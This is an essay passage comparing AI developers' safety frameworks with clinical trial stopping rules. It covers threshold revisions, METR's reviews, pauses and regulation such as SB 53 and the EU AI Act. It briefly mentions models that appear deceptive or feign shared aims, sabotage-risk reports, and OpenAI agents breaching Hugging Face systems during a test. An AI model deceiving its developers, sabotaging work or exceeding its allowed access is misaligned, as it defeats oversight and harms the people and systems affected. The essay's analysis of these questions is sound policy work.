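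A clause of this kind would look strange in a trial protocol, since no ethics committee would let a sponsor raise a dose past its limit because a rival had done so. But a drug company that stops a trial does not leave anyone else's patients worse off, whereas Anthropic argues that an AI developer could harm people outside the company by stopping.

### The case for flexible policies

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was that total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections determine how fast AI advances, and the careful one may lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

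Supporters of flexibility can add that early thresholds were often wrong. Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger safeguards if a model showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. A year later the company concluded that these abilities, at that level, did not justify the stronger safeguards, and it made the threshold a prompt for further testing instead. A company bound to its original text would have spent effort on safeguards it no longer thought justified, and perhaps neglected a worse danger. Dose-escalation teams can draw on decades of experience with toxic drugs when they write a rule, but nobody had comparable experience with AI models in 2023.

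Anthropic found that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance, and that a fixed set might miss new risks or be too conservative. It therefore requires an argument that a model is safe instead of a pass on a specified test. It also found lists of required controls too rigid for future models. A team can satisfy a list and still leave an obvious gap, much as the team in Rennes stayed within its stopping rules while a volunteer was in the hospital.

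A promise to pause also misleads the governments and employees who rely on it if the company would not really pause while its competitors kept going. Anthropic now separates the plans it expects to carry out whatever other companies do from the standards it hopes the industry will adopt. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals and reports on whether it meets them. It describes these as public goals rather than hard commitments, but expects them to prompt different parts of the company to do work they would otherwise postpone.

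Critics of the rewrite have replies to most of these arguments. Every leading developer can argue that its own pause would only help less careful rivals, and if all of them do, nobody pauses. A leader also affects how fast its rivals move. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead "also accelerates the field." The early thresholds may have been wrong, but that is a reason to let someone revise them and doesn't show that the developer should be able to do so alone.

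On November 18, 2026, the Future of Life Institute published a statement in which prominent figures condemned Anthropic's pursuit of AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, claims that Anthropic's leaders warn the public about uncontrollable systems while telling potential investors that self-improving AI is their competitive advantage. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* names the Center for AI Safety as the organizer of a statement from the same day that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The organizers also cite the February decision.

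The argument about competitors is serious and has no close parallel in drug trials, but it supports a narrower exception than the one Anthropic adopted. A company could promise to pause unless a named outside body agreed that a rival was close behind and less careful. Anthropic judges for itself whether its rivals' conduct releases it from the promise. If the comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report, which is a real check, though an internal one.

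### Changing a rule as it begins to bind

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since 2023. Some changes made it stricter. In April 2026, for example, the trust gained the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Others narrowed a requirement shortly before it mattered.

On May 14, 2025, eight days before announcing that it was applying its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, Anthropic changed the ASL-3 security standard. The threats excluded from the standard had included only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the change extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that few employees were capable of stealing a model. This reason is plausible, but a trial sponsor that narrowed its definition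 of a DLT the week before the first patient's results would have had to persuade a regulator that the change was justified.

Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research twice in 2026. In April, it specified that the threshold meant doubling the rate of progress, not the productivity of researchers, which would probably be easier to double. On July 8, it specified that the threshold would not be met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if AI tools were making it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. For example, if AI doubled the pace of research while a shortage of chips halved it, the threshold would not be met under the July wording. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend is not evidence of that.

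Both changes made the threshold harder to reach, and the second came a week before the date when METR thinks the threshold may have been crossed. But Anthropic recorded the changes publicly, as the vemurafenib investigators did with their two definitions of a DLT, and it declared the narrower threshold met four months later. That counts against the suspicion that it changed the wording to avoid this result.

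OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after a model called Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a cybersecurity test. Constantin (2026), *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that in July the company also disbanded the team that assesses such risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

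OpenAI applied its existing framework without waiting for the revised one. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on September 1, announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold and required stronger safeguards. A breach is a good reason to revise safety rules, and the revision could make the framework stricter or looser, but the people bound by the existing threshold were also deciding what would replace it.

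*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes a test for this kind of drift, which is to imagine the triggers people would have written in 2020, such as an AI system that appears deceptive or pretends to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things or come close, so according to this argument companies should now pause, as they would have promised to. The exercise is useful for showing how easily people get used to a warning sign, but it is weaker as a guide to action. People in 2020 might have chosen poor triggers, and it is easy in hindsight to pick the ones that have been met.

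### Small breaches and missed capabilities

According to Anthropic (2026), a review of whether it followed its own policy in the first year found that one round of tests had finished three days late and that the company had replaced a specified test without first updating the policy. Some tests had also left out basic methods of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts.

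The late tests resemble the irregular cohorts in cancer trials, which rarely matter much by themselves. The weak tests are more like a dose-limiting toxicity that is never reported to the committee, because they may miss a model's dangerous capabilities. Anthropic thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. It responded by tracking these gaps and making the policy more flexible, including by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. The longer interval may have improved the tests, but it also relaxed a deadline the company had missed so that it could easily comply.

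### Caution that no rule required

In May 2025, Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, without having established that the model had reached the threshold for them. Unlike with earlier models, the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make chemical, biological or similar weapons, so it treated the threshold as met while it continued to study the question.

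Anthropic used its judgment here to be cautious, like an investigator who holds a dose that the rule would let the team raise. As with Intellia's pause, it acted before the facts were settled. But the choice was less demanding than stopping a trial, because Anthropic released the model on the same day it announced the safeguards.

The company did something similar in February 2026, when it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like." It still published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its users' work, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than a predecessor.

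Developers made larger sacrifices in the autumn of 2026. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, reports that OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training after finding that Astra might have reached the Critical level. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on November 30 Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

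Anthropic's pause is good evidence for the flexible side. Nine months after giving up its commitment to pause unilaterally, the company paused unilaterally, a right it had explicitly kept. But the threshold concerns automated research inside the company, which a pause in releases would not by itself slow. And because the pause was voluntary, Anthropic can end it whenever it chooses. Similarly, the team in the Pennsylvania gene therapy trial sometimes stopped and consulted the FDA, but this protection failed when the team later decided not to.

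### Who outside the company can refuse

METR is the closest thing these policies have had to an independent monitoring committee. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support the claim that the risk was very low. But Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, and a critical review does not block a model.

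Anthropic also controlled what METR could publish. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. METR could state its main conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had been made. Readers therefore cannot check much of the reasoning behind METR's independent opinion.

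Developers have proposed stronger arrangements. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts two plans from June 2026. The evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a deployment. Under Anthropic's plan, which resembled aviation regulation, the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also warns against regulatory power that is too broad or heavy-handed.

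In November, Amodei went further and proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators embedded inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This waiting period is the easiest rule in the proposal to measure, since anyone with the dates could check it. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he does not specify what evidence would convince it.

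Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators. With access like an employee's, they could compare the company's reports with its internal records, as an inspector compares a committee's listings with hospital charts. They would be a stronger safeguard if the company could not end the arrangement.

The White House has also obtained voluntary promises from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The agreement carries out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed in September. Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check. The companies also choose and pay their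 auditors.

GovAI notes that company policies of this kind served as a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the European Union's AI Act. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer can therefore be fined for breaking its own published rule, but it still writes the thresholds and can change them without anyone's approval. Anthropic says it handles the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate documents, so a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy would not necessarily break California law.

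The EU's AI Act gives an outside authority more power. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it, which is the nearest equivalent to the FDA's hold on Intellia's trials. The Commission's power mainly concerns models on the European market, and it is less clear how far it extends to a model that a company uses only in its own research.
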